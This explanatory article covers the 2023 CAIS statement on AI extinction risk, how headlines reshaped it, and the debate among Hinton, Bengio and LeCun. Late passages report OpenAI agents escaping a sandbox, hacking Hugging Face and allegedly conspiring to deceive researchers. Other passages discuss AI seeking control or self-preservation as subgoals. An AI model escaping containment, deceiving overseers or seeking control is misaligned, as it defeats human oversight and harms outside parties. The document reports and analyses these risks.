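# "The godfathers of AI warn of extinction": the headlines about the 2023 Center for AI Safety statement

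## What did the 2023 statement say, and who are the "godfathers of AI"?

Headlines such as "The godfathers of AI warn of extinction" refer to a 22-word sentence about the danger that artificial intelligence might wipe out humanity. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published it on 30 May 2023 with several hundred signatures. The first two names listed were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, computer scientists whose research underlies most current AI and whom the press often calls godfathers of the field. Yann LeCun shares that nickname with them, as well as the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science. LeCun did not sign and has publicly rejected the idea that AI threatens human survival, so the headlines are true of only two of the three men.

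### The sentence and its preamble

The statement is a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Extinction means the death of every human being. That is narrower than catastrophe, since a war or a disease could kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave most of humanity alive.

DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the short statement does not describe the risks, their severity, how to reduce them or who should do the work. The statement also contains no probability or date.

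The Center for AI Safety's (CAIS) *Statement on AI Risk* opens with a preamble more than twice as long as the one-sentence statement below it. CAIS writes that experts, journalists, policymakers and the public increasingly discuss a wide range of "important and urgent risks from AI", but that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe of them. CAIS aims to overcome that difficulty and open up discussion, and to create "common knowledge" of the growing number of experts and public figures who take the severe risks seriously.

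In game theory, a fact is common knowledge in a group when everybody knows it, everybody knows that the others know it, and so on. This idea explains why CAIS cared about the names on the statement as much as its wording. A researcher who privately worries about extinction but expects colleagues to laugh has a good reason to keep quiet, and the colleagues may be keeping quiet for the same reason. A public list of signatories can break that silence by showing them that others share the worry, without any new argument about AI.

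Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of CAIS, described the statement's purpose similarly in an interview with Roose (2023) for *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. He called it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their fears only in private, and said that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers". *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on the web forum LessWrong, expressed hope of moving the subject further into the "overton window", the range of opinions people can voice publicly without losing respectability.

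Hendrycks also tried to head off the objection that warning about extinction distracts from nearer harms. According to a CNN story carried by WRAL TechWire, he wrote on Twitter that societies can manage several risks at once, and that the choice was "not 'either/or' but 'yes/and'". A week later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* listed misinformation, bias, cyberattacks and weaponisation as other risks that need attention. The warning was also not about the chatbots of the day. In KSL's *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts say in new warning*, an Associated Press story, Hendrycks said that nobody was blaming GPT-4 or ChatGPT for "these sorts of concerns". He compared the signatories to nuclear physicists in the 1930s, who could urge caution before anyone had built a bomb.

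### How the statement came about

The idea of a single sentence came from David Krueger, then an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Cambridge. Krueger told the Associated Press that people used to mock him for worrying about existential risk from AI, meaning the chance of extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. He thought some scientists held back because they did not want to seem to suggest that AI was conscious or "doing something magic". In his view, a system can be dangerous without self-awareness or goals of its own. He was not committed to one account of how things might go wrong, but he said the most controversial possibility historically was extinction caused by AI systems that escape control.

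CAIS first showed the statement to a few prominent AI experts, including Hinton. Roose reported that it then reached several major AI companies, where some employees signed it. CAIS released it on the day the US-EU Trade and Technology Council met in Sweden, where politicians and technology executives expected to discuss regulation.

Hendrycks wanted the statement to be short so that people who disagreed about the most likely dangers, or about the remedies, could sign the same text. Every added proposal would have given somebody a reason to refuse. He told Roose that CAIS had not wanted to campaign for 30 different measures at once, because such a long list "dilutes the message".

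This choice sacrificed detail for broader support from signatories who wanted different things. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, favoured government licences for the makers of the largest models and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Bengio, as DW reported, recommended forbidding AI systems, for the time being, from pursuing goals and taking actions in the real world. A company could operate comfortably under a licence but find Bengio's restriction ruinous. The statement mentioned neither proposal, so both men could sign it.

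In March 2023, before the CAIS statement, another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, published a much longer letter asking AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed it, including Elon Musk and Bengio (Goudarzi, 2023). Leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not sign that letter and rejected the pause, but senior people at all three signed the CAIS sentence, which asked nothing specific of them.

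According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), staff verified signatories by email or through personal contact. People who wanted to sign later could fill in a form on the website, which triggered a verification message. Readers can therefore be confident that Hinton and Bengio did sign, but the procedure doesn't show how strongly any signatory holds the view or how much time they have spent on it.

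### Who signed

More than 350 people had signed by the first day. CAIS gave almost every name one of two labels, "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". An archived copy of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) from 31 May lists the heads of two AI companies, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, among the scientists, and Altman among the other notable figures.

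Much of the list's credibility came from university AI researchers. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Peter Norvig, who together wrote the standard textbook on AI, both signed. So did Ian Goodfellow, who wrote a standard textbook on deep learning with Bengio, and Andrew Barto, co-author of the standard work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Several signatories worked at Chinese institutions, including Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

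Besides chief executives, the signatories from AI companies included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and David Silver, who had led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo at DeepMind. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and Eric Horvitz, its chief scientific officer, also signed. They were all warning about a technology that their own employers were racing to build, which Roose remarked was unusual.

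A third group of signatories had little to do with computing. It included the philosophers Daniel Dennett and David Chalmers, the legal scholar Laurence Tribe, the climate scientist Alan Robock and Stephen Luby, a professor of infectious diseases. Public figures also signed, including Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the musician Grimes. These signatures show how widely the concern had spread, but they add nothing to the technical case. The press release lists Hinton, Bengio and Martin Hellman as Turing Award winners, but Hellman won his for work in cryptography, and CAIS itself did not class him as an AI scientist.

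The list kept growing after the first day. Bill Gates and US congressman Ted Lieu are near the top of the current version but were not in the 31 May copy. Within a week, CAIS reported signatories from more than two dozen countries.

The leaders of Meta, a large AI developer, were conspicuously absent from the signatories. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, reproduced the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) announcement with the words "Meta has not signed", while the release on the CAIS website has "leaders from Meta have not signed". The second wording is more accurate, because the longer list that CAIS later published includes two Meta employees, a research scientist and a director of marketing science. It does not include LeCun, who led the company's AI research.

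### Three researchers and a nickname

The "godfathers of AI" earned the nickname for their work on neural networks. A neural network is a computer program, loosely modelled on the brain, made of layers of simple, connected units. Each connection has a numerical weight that sets how strongly one unit affects another. Programmers train a network to recognise cats by giving it many labelled pictures, rather than by writing rules. A learning algorithm adjusts the weights until pictures of cats reliably produce the answer "cat". This method is called "deep learning" when the network has many layers.

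For a long time most computer scientists thought little of neural networks. According to Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth*, the idea of reaching AI through them was in disrepute when Hinton began graduate work at the University of Edinburgh in 1972. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had published *Perceptrons*, a book on an early version of such networks, three years before. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun persisted, often together. At a panel discussion in Montreal, according to the events company RE•WORK, Bengio recalled meeting LeCun when Bengio was a master's student and LeCun was doing postdoctoral research with Hinton. LeCun later invited Bengio to work with him.

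*Turing Award 2018* (kongchung, 2021), a Chinese-language summary of the official list of achievements behind the award, credits Hinton with work on backpropagation, the procedure by which most networks learn. Backpropagation compares the network's answer with the right one, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and changes every weight slightly to reduce the error. Hinton also worked on Boltzmann machines, networks that learn the statistical patterns in data.

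LeCun developed convolutional networks, which pass the same small filter over every part of an image, so they can detect an edge or an ear wherever it appears. He also improved backpropagation. Bengio's contributions include probabilistic models of sequences, such as the words in a sentence, and word embeddings, which represent each word as a long list of numbers, with similar lists for words with similar meanings. With Goodfellow and others, he introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fakes and another is trained to tell them from real examples. Training them against each other improves both.

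The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which gives the Turing Award, announced the prize on 27 March 2019. It honoured the three for "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" that had made deep neural networks a critical component of computing (ACM, 2019). The award carries $1 million, and many people call it the Nobel Prize of computing. Hinton took it as a sign that computer scientists had accepted that "this stuff isn't crazy", he said in the University of Toronto's *A.M. Turing Award, the 'Nobel Prize of computing,' given to Hinton*.

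ACM titled its release on the award "Fathers of the Deep Learning Revolution", but journalists preferred "godfathers". On the day of the announcement, the technology site BGR ran the headline *The 'godfathers of AI' just won this year's Turing Award* (2019), and Bloomberg News also used "godfathers" in a headline. A few days later, Vanian (2019) wrote in *Fortune*'s *Eye on A.I* that the three were "otherwise known as the 'godfathers of deep learning'". Vanian's wording and the quotation marks in BGR's headline suggest that the name was already in use before the award. RE•WORK's undated account of the Montreal panel also calls all three men "Godfathers of AI".

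"Godfather of AI" is an informal title that can refer to all three men or to Hinton alone. Four days before CAIS published the statement, for example, Hinton gave a talk at King's College, Cambridge, called *A Conversation with the Godfather of AI* (King's E-Lab, 2023).

By then the three had different ties to the companies building AI. Bengio was a professor at the University of Montreal and scientific director of Mila, the AI research institute there. Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, had for years split his time between the university and Google, where he was a vice president and engineering fellow. He left Google that same month to speak more freely about AI's potential harms, and told CNN he had "suddenly" realised "that these things are getting smarter than us". LeCun was a professor at New York University and still led AI research at Meta.

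## How did the headlines change what the statement said?

People who signed the 2023 statement agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. They also accepted that some risk exists, since nobody can reduce a risk of zero. Most headlines reported only the risk, and some journalists added a deadline or a demand that the signatories had never endorsed.

### What the sentence commits a signatory to

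A researcher can accept that a risk of extinction exists, and sign the statement, without thinking extinction is likely. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can sign, and so can someone who puts it at one in two. Even the lower figure could justify the word "priority", because a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts, on average, to eight million deaths.

The words "from AI" don't specify how AI would cause extinction. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan took the phrase to imply "an autonomous rogue agent", and objected that people misusing AI would do such harm sooner. But CAIS also worried about human misuse. According to the BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts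 warn*, the scenarios on the CAIS website included chemical weapons built with drug-discovery tools and regimes that use AI for surveillance and censorship. Someone whose only fear was a terrorist with an AI-designed weapon could therefore sign the statement without contradiction.

This openness irritated a professor of AI who knew and respected many of the signatories. In Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*, the professor complained that the signatories had offered "no tangible scenario" for such an extreme event. CAIS listed eight categories of risk elsewhere on its site, but the professor could see how extinction might follow from only one of them, weaponisation.

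"Alongside" is also ambiguous. A signatory may mean only that AI belongs on the list of global priorities with pandemics and nuclear war, or that it matters just as much as they do. A city council can list road repairs alongside flood defences without believing that potholes are as dangerous as floods. Reuters chose the stronger meaning. Its report, which The Business Standard published as *Experts raise 'risk of extinction' from AI*, said the signatories were urging policymakers to put the risks "at par".

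The sentence recommends no policy either, as Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*, noted for *Fortune*.

### Eight headlines compared

Two outlets' headlines stayed close to the statement. The Guardian's *Risk of extinction by AI should be global priority, say experts* (Abdul, 2023) kept the call for priority. The full headline of *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* (Vincent), from the Australian broadcaster ABC, also included the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. News 12 in New York ran the Associated Press story under a much blunter headline, *Artificial intelligence threatens extinction, experts say in new warning* (2023). The Canadian technology site BetaKit led with the two laureates' names in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio warn “risk of extinction from AI” in public letter*. The table compares these four headlines with those of the New York Times,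 the BBC, *Fortune* and CAIS's own press release.

| Source | Headline | Kept | Dropped | Added or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdul, the Guardian | "Risk of extinction by AI should be global priority, say experts" | Risk and priority | Pandemics and nuclear war | "Experts" as the speakers |
| Vincent, ABC | "Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ..." | Risk, priority and both comparisons | "Mitigating" | "Warns"; "like" for "alongside" |
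| Roose, New York Times | "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn" | Risk | Priority and both comparisons | "Poses", a direct assertion |
| BBC | "Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn" | Possibility of extinction | Priority and both comparisons | "Could lead to" for "risk" |
| Associated Press, on News 12 | "Artificial intelligence threatens extinction, experts say in new warning" | "Extinction" | "Risk", priority and both comparisons | "Threatens" |
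| BetaKit | "Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio warn 'risk of extinction from AI' in public letter" | Risk | Priority and both comparisons | Two signatories' names |
| Bove, *Fortune* | "... A.I. poses a 'risk of extinction' on par with pandemics and nuclear warfare" | Risk and both comparisons | Priority | "On par with" for "alongside"; Altman's name |
| Center for AI Safety, press release | "Top AI Scientists Warn: Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War" | Risk and nuclear war | Priority and pandemics | "On Scale with" for "alongside" |

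Six of the eight headlines omit the statement's only claim, that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatories assumed that the risk exists, and the headline writers reported that assumption as the news.

The New York Times and BBC headlines changed the statement's emphasis more than they misreported it. Wanting to reduce the risk of extinction from AI implies believing that AI poses one, and a risk of extinction is a possibility of extinction, so both headlines follow from the statement. The words "risk of extinction" were in the text itself. "Threatens" is harder to defend, because people usually use that word for a danger that is likely or close. KSL ran the Associated Press story with the milder "raises risk of extinction".

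CAIS itself stretched the statement further than many newspapers did. The phrase "On Scale with Nuclear War" in its press release compares the size of two dangers, but the signatories had agreed only that both should be global priorities. CAIS also wrote in the release that the signatories were "establishing" extinction risk as one of the world's most important problems. Hendrycks told Vincent that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". Journalists who wrote that experts "warn" were repeating a verb CAIS had used.

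Some people who shared the signatories' aim blamed the statement's wording for the alarm. Nicole Janssen, a co-founder of the Edmonton company AltaML, told BetaKit that the company agreed with the statement in principle, but nobody there had signed it because they found the wording "overly alarmist and fear-mongering". The professor in Freethink likewise thought any statement worded this way was bound to frighten people.

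### Where the nickname appeared

None of the eight headlines contains the word "godfather". Most outlets used "experts" or "industry leaders", as in The Independent's *Mitigating ‘extinction’ from AI should be ‘global priority’, experts say*, and kept the nickname for the article. IBTimes UK came a little closer to the idea of founding fathers with *AI pioneers claim AI could bring about the extinction of humanity*. Canada's The Logic used surnames in Hemmadi (2023), *Hinton, Bengio, Altman sign letter warning of ‘risk of extinction’ from AI*. The Verge added an unusually helpful line under its headline, *Top AI researchers and CEOs warn against ‘risk of extinction’*, telling readers that the warning "will divide experts".

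The nickname was common in the articles themselves, often for Hinton alone. The Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien introduced him as "the godfather of artificial intelligence". AppleInsider, a site for Apple users, put "godfather of AI" directly below its headline, *AI could lead humanity to extinction if not controlled, claims experts*. That line also has the experts claiming that AI "must be strictly controlled", which the statement does not mention.

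A much closer match to "The godfathers of AI warn of extinction" is The Daily Beast's October 2025 headline, *‘Godfathers of AI’ Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*. That article was about a different statement. Its more than 2,000 signers, including Hinton and Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that could outthink humans) until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. The 2023 statement included no call for a ban, so readers who remember the godfathers demanding one may be thinking of the 2025 statement.

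### Mistakes about the three men

Quartz reported that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had all signed the 2023 statement. LeCun had not signed it, but a copy of the page from 23 November 2025 still contains the claim.

The mistake may have come from CAIS's press release, which advertised "Three Turing Award winners". A journalist who remembered that the godfathers shared the prize could easily have assumed that the third winner was LeCun, not Martin Hellman. This is only a guess, and the same line of the release names Hellman. Another possible source is background paragraphs by the BBC and others, which named all three godfathers just after the list of signatories. The award was a poor clue to LeCun's position, because CAIS's list now includes another winner, Joseph Sifakis, who received the prize for 2007.

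*Fortune* made a subtler error on 31 May. Eleanor Pringle's article was mainly about Bengio, who had told the BBC that he felt "lost" as he watched what was happening to AI. But its opening claimed that all three godfathers were unhappy with the technology's direction and had turned to "warning the industry" to slow down. Much further down, Pringle described LeCun as "far less worried" and reported that he had rejected calls for delay. Anyone who read only the opening would have thought LeCun held the opposite view. Bove had avoided this error in the same magazine a day earlier by calling Hinton and Bengio "two of the Godfathers".

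Other journalists needed only a few more words to be accurate. Roose described Hinton and Bengio as "two of the three" Turing Award winners and added that LeCun "had not signed as of Tuesday". The Reuters report in The Business Standard also used "two of the three", and the BBC reported that LeCun considered such warnings overblown.

### NPR's opening sentence

Articles had more room than headlines, and some reporters used it to add claims. NPR's story, which ran as MPR News' *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI*, opens by announcing a "dire warning" from AI experts and then summarises it. Four parts of the summary are missing from the statement:

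- **AI models "could soon be smarter and more powerful than us".** The statement does not mention intelligence or power, and "soon" is a forecast that it does not make.
- **"It is time to impose limits".** The statement asks for priority, which a government could also give by paying for safety research.
- **The limits should stop AI models from taking "control over humans".** This is one way in which extinction might come about, and the statement does not describe any.
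- **They should also stop AI models from trying to "destroy the world".** Extinction would end humanity, but the rest of the world could carry on.

NPR had grounds for some of this. Hinton had told NPR that AI might outperform its creators in "maybe only five years", and Altman had asked the US Senate for regulation. But these were the opinions of individual signatories, and NPR attributed them to the whole group. A day later, Michigan Public put the call for limits in a headline, *Experts issue a dire warning about AI and encourage limits be imposed* (2023).

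### What the signatories believed

Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security who signed the statement, publicly objected to the coverage. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, posted on 1 June 2023, he wrote that the headlines in the New York Times and on the BBC had surprised him. He did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He thought the danger was similar to that of pandemics and nuclear war, worth taking seriously but "not something to panic over", and he had believed that the statement said this.

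When Schneier agreed to sign, he had been thinking about technologies that grow too powerful for the systems that govern them. He put AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons "in the same bucket", and thought the world could surely spend as much effort on AI risk as on future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar". So he read "alongside" as a comparison of effort and overlooked the word "extinction".

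The two headlines were a fair account of the sentence Schneier had signed, and he more or less conceded this. He wrote that he should have "focused on the word 'extinction'" instead of the comparison, and that he should learn not to sign group statements. His admission undermines the list of signatories more than the press coverage, because his signature did not mean he accepted the risk that the sentence assumes. Nobody can tell from one case how many others signed without accepting it.

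Schneier also agreed with Lazar and colleagues' broader claim that most signatories believed runaway AI was "a way off yet" and would require a significant scientific advance that nobody could anticipate. If so, Lazar and colleagues argued, harms that AI was already causing or was sure to worsen, such as inequality, deserved more weight. They added that anyone who believed current systems or their immediate successors might kill everybody should be calling for those systems to be shut down rather than made safer.

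Lazar and colleagues cited no survey for their claim about the signatories, and it only partly fits Hinton and Bengio. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, published in June 2023, Bengio agreed that AI still lacked "fundamental pieces", especially for reasoning. But he thought it quite possible that existing proposals for supplying them would radically improve performance within a few years. That August, in *Personal and psychological dimensions of AI*, he expected human-level AI in "5 to 20 years with 90% confidence". He had previously estimated decades to centuries.

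Hinton's estimates were similar. TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* reported that the two men had separately arrived at a range of 5 to 20 years for AI that outperforms humans at all tasks. That spring, Hinton had told NPR that it might be only five years and the Washington Post that superintelligent AI could be only 20 years away. Even LeCun may have changed his mind. Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, told a US Senate subcommittee in July that many top researchers, "including us three", had revised their estimates of when AI would reach human levels of broad competence.

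Only the upper end of the 5-to-20-year range could reasonably count as "a way off". The estimates also test the claim only indirectly, because they concern AI that matches or outperforms people, which need not escape control. They do provide an answer to the challenge about shutting systems down. Safety work may take years, so someone who expects the danger in 5 to 20 years can consistently tolerate today's systems and still want that work done urgently. Lazar and colleagues may have been right about most of the several hundred signatories, but Hinton and Bengio expected powerful AI sooner than that description suggests.

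## Why did LeCun reject the warning, and what did Hinton and Bengio answer?

LeCun responded to the 2023 statement on Twitter the day CAIS published it. He wrote that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it did not exist yet. He thought it premature to discuss how to make human-level AI safe before researchers had a basic design for even "dog-level AI". Some reports of the statement also quoted a ruder remark of his, that AI researchers mostly reacted to prophecies of doom by "face palming", but he had posted it earlier in May, before the statement came out.

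He explained the dog comparison to CNBC in June, in remarks carried by Citi Newsroom. He said an AI system trained on text could pass the US bar exam but could not load a dishwasher, which a ten-year-old could "learn in 10 minutes". He argued that most human knowledge has nothing to do with language, so a system that learns only from text misses most of it. He later used a house cat in the comparison instead of a dog. Digital Watch's *AI pioneer says concerns over AI are exaggerated* mentions the cat version and his verdict, in the Wall Street Journal, that the existential threat was "complete B.S.".

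LeCun called the threat "preposterously ridiculous" in June 2023 (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*), but the three men agreed on more than that phrase suggests. LeCun had "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, and Bengio accepted that the AI of the time was nowhere near posing an existential risk, according to Digital Trends. They disagreed about how soon more capable machines would arrive and whether people could keep control of them.

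### Would an intelligent machine want control?

LeCun thinks people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with dominance. He told the BBC that the idea was "a projection of human nature on machines". On Twitter he argued that even among humans, the smartest people are not the ones who dominate the rest. In his view, a machine would try to take over only if somebody designed it to, and engineers would obviously design it not to. He still held this view in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), where he compared future AI systems to a staff of research assistants who might be better scientists than their employers, and said that "we will still be their boss".

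Hinton's answer is that an AI system might seek control even without a drive to dominate. A system working towards a goal will set itself subgoals, the intermediate steps that help it get there. Someone who wants to reach another city, for example, sets the subgoal of getting to the station without being told to. Staying in operation and having more control are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system might pursue both as subgoals.

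In a September 2026 interview with the Atlantic, covered in Ma's *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (2026), Hinton imagined an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might decide to get rid of people. A really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide in order to live in a better world. Hinton therefore accepts that greater intelligence could make AI safer, provided its main concern is human well-being. At present, he said of AI systems, "their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them". He added that even a benevolent superintelligence might often take control from people to get things done.

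Bengio has a similar worry. *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which first ran in October 2025, reported his warning about machines with their own "preservation goals".

Both sides found support in an incident in July 2026. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped their sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from the outside world. They then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". Hinton also stressed that the agents were pursuing an assigned goal, which was to exploit a software flaw. But he added that they had worked out how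 to collaborate and conspired to deceive the researchers.

LeCun is probably right that a better sandbox would have stopped the agents. But if Hinton's description is accurate, the incident undermines LeCun's claim that harmful behaviour has to be designed in. The agents could have used deception without being asked to if it helped them finish the task. Hiding a hack is still far less serious than taking control of humanity, and the incident can't show whether a more capable system would go that far.

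### Are language models a dead end?

LeCun's second argument is about the technology. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. According to *Fortune* (2023), he predicted that LLMs would be a passing fad. Brown University (2026) reported that in April 2026 he said the industry had invested hundreds of billions of dollars in the belief that LLMs would reach human-level intelligence, and called this "complete BS".

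LeCun gave his reasons in the conversation with Manyika. Predicting text is manageable because a language has a finite number of words, so a model can assign a probability to each. Nobody knows how to do this for every possible next frame of a video. The physical world is full of details that no system can predict, so LeCun thinks a system should learn to ignore them. Physicists do this when they predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without tracking individual molecules. LeCun's own design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), is meant to learn simplified descriptions of this kind and make predictions within them.

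The second thing he finds lacking is a "world model", which predicts how a possible action would change the current state of the world. A system with a world model can plan by searching for actions that would lead to a desired result. LeCun argues that this lets people handle unfamiliar situations, and that a pure LLM cannot do it. Developers can train an LLM on experts' answers to common questions, but he says they will always miss some unusual ones, and then "you get nonsense". In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he also lists persistent memory among the abilities that intelligent behaviour requires.

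Hinton and Bengio can accept much of this and still be worried. Bengio's 2023 FAQ made clear that he thought the missing pieces might arrive within a few years. He also sets a much lower threshold for concern. In *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, an interview published by 80000_Hours (2026), he said that he did not find even a 1% chance of a terrible outcome "acceptable". Someone with that view would need to be nearly certain that human-level AI was far away before putting off safety work, and LeCun's technical argument doesn't establish that.

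LeCun's argument about the weaknesses of LLMs also covers only one route to human-level AI, and he is working on another. If his world models succeed, they will produce machines that can plan, which is the ability Hinton's argument about subgoals depends on. The weaknesses of LLMs may therefore delay the danger, but they can't remove it, and LeCun has to rely on his other arguments once such machines exist.

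### Could engineers make AI safe as they made jets safe?

LeCun told the BBC in June 2023 that asking how to make superhuman AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had built a turbojet yet, so engineers had nothing to work on. They later made jet engines extremely reliable by improving them step by step, and he expects AI to develop the same way. He also said, according to TechSpot, that "if you realize it's not safe you just don't build it".

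LeCun compared AI to jets again in Seoul on 12 October 2026. He claimed that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He argued that AI advances gradually in many separate fields, so a system with superhuman powers could not suddenly appear and rule over people.

Hinton objects that humanity might not survive a serious mistake. In an interview with the Guardian that same month, summarised in Chinese by 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), he said that if AI goes wrong and takes over, people will not get a second chance. After an aircraft crash, by contrast, investigators could examine the wreckage and manufacturers could change the next aircraft.

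In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio points to the risks created by several private companies racing towards human-level AI and beyond. This race makes "just don't build it" harder to rely on. A company that suspects its design is unsafe may build it anyway because it expects a competitor to do so.

The three men's underlying disagreement is about warning signs. LeCun's method works if dangerous systems fail in small ways first and developers respond in time. The events of 2026 partly support him, since the agents' escape was a visible failure that humanity easily survived. But OpenAI disclosed more hacks in September, and Ma reported that some had happened after the company added extra safeguards. LeCun could fairly reply that early jet engines also needed more than one round of repairs. That is reassuring only if people can still make repairs after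 every failure, and surviving several failures doesn't guarantee that they will be able to repair the next one.

### The arguments in public

In the spring of 2023, before CAIS published its statement, LeCun told the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on Facebook that he did not think either Hinton or Bengio believed AI would kill everyone "with any significant probability". Aaronson replied that Hinton had recently called the possibility "not inconceivable" and that Bengio had signed the letter asking for a six-month pause.

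LeCun's description was doubtful then and soon became untenable. Hinton said that year that there was a roughly 10% chance AI would have catastrophic consequences for humanity, and he raised the figure a year later, according to 凤凰网. Bengio argued against LeCun on stage in Toronto within weeks of signing the CAIS statement.

Bengio and LeCun debated the resolution that "AI research and development poses an existential threat" at the Munk Debate of 22 June 2023. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023) lists Bengio and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark in favour, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, against. The audience voted before and after the debate. In the first vote, 67% agreed with the resolution and 33% disagreed, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a post on LessWrong.

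Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions. This suggests a final vote of about 64% to 36%, although Global Nerdy, a technology blog, put the gain for LeCun's side at 4%. LeCun and Mitchell won because the rules gave victory to the side that gained votes, but almost two thirds of the audience still disagreed with them. The result is weak evidence of persuasion. The voting system failed at the end and attendees had to vote by email, so a shift of three or four points may partly reflect who voted.

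The argument resumed in October, when LeCun called on the "silent majority" of AI scientists and engineers to speak up. He meant those who did not believe in extinction scenarios, or who believed that people could make AI safe and that open-source platforms, which are published for anyone to use and modify, were the best way to do it. Bengio disagreed with him on Facebook, and openness became part of the dispute. LeCun believed that publishing a model lets more people find and fix its faults. But if a model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can't take it back once other people have copies.

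TIME's *Yann LeCun* reports that LeCun compared existential fears to an "apocalyptic cult" and sparred with his fellow laureates, Hinton and Bengio. "I could stay silent, but it's not so much my style", he told the magazine.

### Where the three stood in late 2026

Hinton had become more worried. On 9 September 2026 the BBC programme Newsnight asked him about a claim by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), Hinton thought 10% was not an unreasonable estimate but said nobody really knew how to make one. He thought it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%. He had once expected 30 to 50 years to pass before such a disaster could happen, and later 10 to 20, but now thought it might be ten or less.

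A month later, Hinton gave the Guardian a range of 10% to 20% over the coming decades. He doesn't offer the two answers as calculations, though taken literally they would put at least half of the danger in the first ten years. After Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that the figure was based on neither science nor research, Hinton replied that he was not making a prediction. He wanted people to understand that something extremely serious could really happen, and he pointed out that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over.

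Huang has a point, since Hinton has no model that produces 10% rather than 3% or 30%. But without such a model, a confident figure near zero is just as hard to defend. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, reported that in November Hinton was still warning, this time of an AI "Chernobyl" and of "alien beings" that could threaten humanity.

Bengio worries about more than extinction. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025), he names three new kinds of catastrophic risk: weak actors causing destructive chaos, strong actors concentrating power, and people losing control to rogue AI. In his earlier FAQ, he counted severe damage to human rights and democracy as a catastrophe, even if most people survived.

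Bengio has also been working on a technical solution, which he calls Scientist AI. The system would explain and predict what happens in the world without pursuing goals of its own. LeCun also wants AI that can predict the world, but he wants it to use those predictions to plan and act, which Bengio's design would leave out. Bengio is still worried about the companies' progress, as CBS News reported on 24 November 2026 under the headline *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

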